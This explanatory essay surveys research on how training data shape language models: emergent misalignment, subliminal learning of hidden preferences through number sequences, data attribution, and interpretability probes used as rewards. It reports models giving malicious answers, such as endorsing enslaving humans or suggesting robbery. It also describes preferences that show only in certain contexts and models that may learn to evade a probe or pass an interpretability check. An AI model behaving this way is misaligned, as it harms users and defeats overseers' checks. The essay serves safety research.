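In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training data contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. What the model learned therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the flawed code, which someone who checked only the code would have missed.

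In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. When tested on 44 unrelated prompts, models trained on correct answers behaved normally, while those trained on either kind of wrong answer were broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which a person checking the data would be more likely to overlook, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

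Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, but it also became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy".

The researchers compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, ran both versions of the model on the 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much more active they had become. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They found ten features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones.

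The most powerful of the ten was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes insecure code or bad advice more probable. But such a character also does other bad things, so the model starts doing those too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identified the persona representation before creating any misaligned models, which makes the representation more likely to be a cause of the misalignment and not just a by-product.

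If this is right, the fine-tuning data taught the model very little new. Instead, the data changed which of its existing characters the model played, so its effect depended on what the model had learned in pretraining. That would also explain why the misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps almost completely removed the misalignment, and training it on correct health advice worked nearly as well.

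It is less certain how common these malicious answers are. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of answers in several ways. The share classified as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which language model judged the answers and whether scores exactly on the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and classified about 5% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A low rate of misaligned answers may therefore show only that the fine-tuning data were unusual.

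The main effect is too large for this to explain all of it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice and found misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, compared with below 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice in the same areas. If training on a taste in art really can make a model slightly malicious, that is another effect developers wouldn't find by reading the data.

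### Numbers that carry a preference

In subliminal learning, the training data contain nothing that would alert an attentive reader, whereas insecure code might. Alex Cloud and co-authors told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model and never saw the instruction about the animal, but it became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. A control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, did not.

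van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 sequences per teacher. They confirmed the effect in the model Qwen2.5-7B and added actors and politicians to the animals. When the teacher's preference was for Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Chess moves also carried preferences, but less strongly than numbers.

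The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. When the animal was an elephant, dog or tiger, the Qwen student became less likely to name it. After fine-tuning on animal numbers, only about half of Qwen's answers still named a single animal as requested.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can be passed on too. The teacher model learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then answered ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, though it remained far behind the teacher. A student from a different base model did not improve.

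### How can numbers teach a preference?

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could happen. One of its outputs affects which numbers it writes and the other how much it likes owls:

numbers = a + b

owls = b

Both weights start at 0. The teacher is a copy of the model with b raised to 1, which makes it like owls and also changes its numbers output from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the original weights is then trained to match the teacher's numbers. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each of them to 0.5. The student's numbers then match the teacher's, and its liking for owls has risen to 0.5 although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a different model, where the liking for owls depended on a third weight that had no effect on numbers, the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

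Cloud and co-authors proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training a student on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the two models must start out the same, since otherwise they wouldn't link the same preference to the same numbers.

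Newer experiments suggest that a shared starting point helps a lot but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia, a small model, that started pretraining from the same or different random weights and were trained on the same data in the same or a different order. Across thousands of experiments, they counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

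| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Even in the last row, far more runs beat the controls than chance would explain, but most of the gains were tiny. The risk from this effect is therefore smaller for a developer who trains a model on the output of an unrelated one than for a developer who uses output from an earlier version of the same model.

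Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers passes on the preference. They counted how often the teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced all the numbers in another model's sequences with random draws at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The new sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family of open models. In OLMo, most of the effect must therefore come from something other than these frequencies.

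Such differences in frequency can be almost impossible to see in a single sequence. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a teacher's sequences from the control's, and it did barely better than guessing. But a student is trained on thousands of sequences. If a number makes up 1.3% of the teacher's output and 1% of the control's, it will appear about 1,300 times in 100,000 numbers rather than 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance.

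The effect can also depend on the fine-tuning method. Many researchers use LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. But Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't always necessary.

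Nief and colleagues also found that a preference may show only in certain contexts. They fine-tuned a Qwen student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and included Qwen's usual opening instruction in every example. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction but only 13% without it, close to the 9% before fine-tuning. A developer who tested the student without the instruction could easily conclude that it had not picked up the preference.

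*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that software can recover the hidden preference from the numbers alone. An automatic search for wording finds approximately what the teacher had been told, even when the data have almost no effect on the student. So the same data can contain a preference that one model learns and another doesn't, and developers can't tell what a particular model will learn by inspecting the data.

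### Tracing a lesson back to the data

Once a developer has noticed a behaviour, they may want to know which training texts caused it. The most direct method would be to remove a text, train the model again and compare the results, but that is far too expensive for a large model. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They ask how much the loss on a chosen test text would change if one training text had counted slightly more:

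change in loss ≈ −ε × (gradient on the test text) · H⁻¹ · (gradient on the training text)

Here ε is the extra weight given to the training text. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that makes the training text more probable also makes the test text more probable. H is a table of how each part of the gradient changes as each model weight changes, and its inverse corrects for how the rest of the training data would respond. In the toy model, the numbers and owls outputs both depend on b, so their gradients overlap and a text made of numbers influences the owls output.

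For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training text they compare, so most searches cover only a small part of the data. The formula assumes small changes, so it can be wrong about the combined effect of thousands of texts. Someone also has to choose the test text first, so influence functions can help explain a behaviour that developers already know about but can't identify behaviours they haven't noticed.

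Comparing features before and after training comes closer to such a list. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was among the 100 features that increased most even when they looked only at the fine-tuning data rather than the 44 test prompts. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and they compared two versions of a model separated by a short fine-tuning run. After months of training on many kinds of data, there would be far more changes to interpret. The comparison also doesn't identify which texts caused each change.

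Vetter and colleagues took 23 features that could make a model misaligned and searched a million web pages for those that activated each feature most. These pages often described fictional villains or people who control and dominate others. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features, 21 of the 23 features became more active, as expected.

But the models did not become coherently misaligned. Even after the researchers had cleaned up a selection of the pages and turned them into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers made no sense. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. The largest model trained on these gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. The rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based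 on randomly chosen pages. So the subject of the pages mattered, but so did something about the format or the way language models write, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The method found texts related to the right feature, yet training on them didn't produce the behaviour, which is a reason for caution about data attribution in general. Vetter and colleagues also point out that their search shows only a correlation. They didn't know what the four models had been trained on, so they searched a public collection of web pages instead. To show that such pages created the features, someone would have to pretrain a model without them.

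### From data to structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need a theory of how data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. Two networks can fit their training data equally well but compute their answers differently, as the networks that fitted ellipses and those that used Newton's law did. Tests can't reveal all such differences in advance. Most methods for making a model behave well work by changing the training data, so they affect its internal structure only indirectly.

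Part of their case comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It compares solutions by their cost, which for n training examples is roughly

n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures how complex a solution is. The solution with the lower cost is more probable given the data. Suppose that the intended solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simpler, unintended one, but its λ is 50 higher. With 10,000 examples, the better predictions save 100, but the added complexity costs about 460, so the theory favours the unintended solution. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and about 576, and the intended solution wins. The data can thus describe exactly what the developers want and still lead to something simpler.

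The theory describes an ideal statistical learner, and ordinary training may not find the solutions that are most probable for such a learner. Researchers have used the theory to study how small language models develop, but developers can't yet use it to predict what a particular document will teach a large one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the objections that such a theory might be out of reach or that developers might manage without one. They answer that relying on trial and error with a powerful and dangerous technology would be unwise.

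### Training with the tools

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training to decide what a model should learn from each text. Its best evidence so far concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to find factual claims in its answers and estimate which were false. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored how well the model had dealt with the mistake, and these scores served as rewards. The labels used to train the probes came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Once trained, the probes cost about a hundredth as much to use as Gemini.

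The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model hallucinated about 31% less when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections without reward training. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. But Gemini also judged the final results, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both the training and the evaluation.

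The usual objection to basing rewards on what a probe measures in a model's own activations is that the model will learn to evade the probe. It could keep making false claims but represent them in a way that the probe no longer recognises. The model would still hallucinate, and the developers could no longer rely on the probe to detect it.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads the new model's text, and the probes use only the copy's activations, so the new model can't increase its reward just by changing how it represents a claim. In their experiments, the probes also still worked on the new model's own activations after training. But the new model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true, and the researchers accept that more training might cause this.

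Their experiment used probes as a source of rewards, so it also doesn't test the most ambitious part of McGrath's plan. In the pirate example, developers would have to accept some parts of a gradient and reject others. That could work well for parts they can identify. But if the data reinforce an unwanted behaviour in several ways and developers recognise only some of them, training can still strengthen the behaviour through the rest.

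Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, hope to use interpretability as an independent check on finished models. But if developers have already used the same tools to shape a model, a good result may show only that the model has learned to pass that check.

McGrath agrees that this is a problem and suggests keeping two sets of tools. Developers could use tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, and reserve slower and more thorough ones, such as AI systems that investigate another model's activations, for the final check. He acknowledges that the two sets may not be fully independent, because the most successful tools so far all rest on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. If a model learned to represent something in a way that breaks this assumption, both sets might fail to detect it. McGrath describes all the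 proposed solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them to train a leading model.
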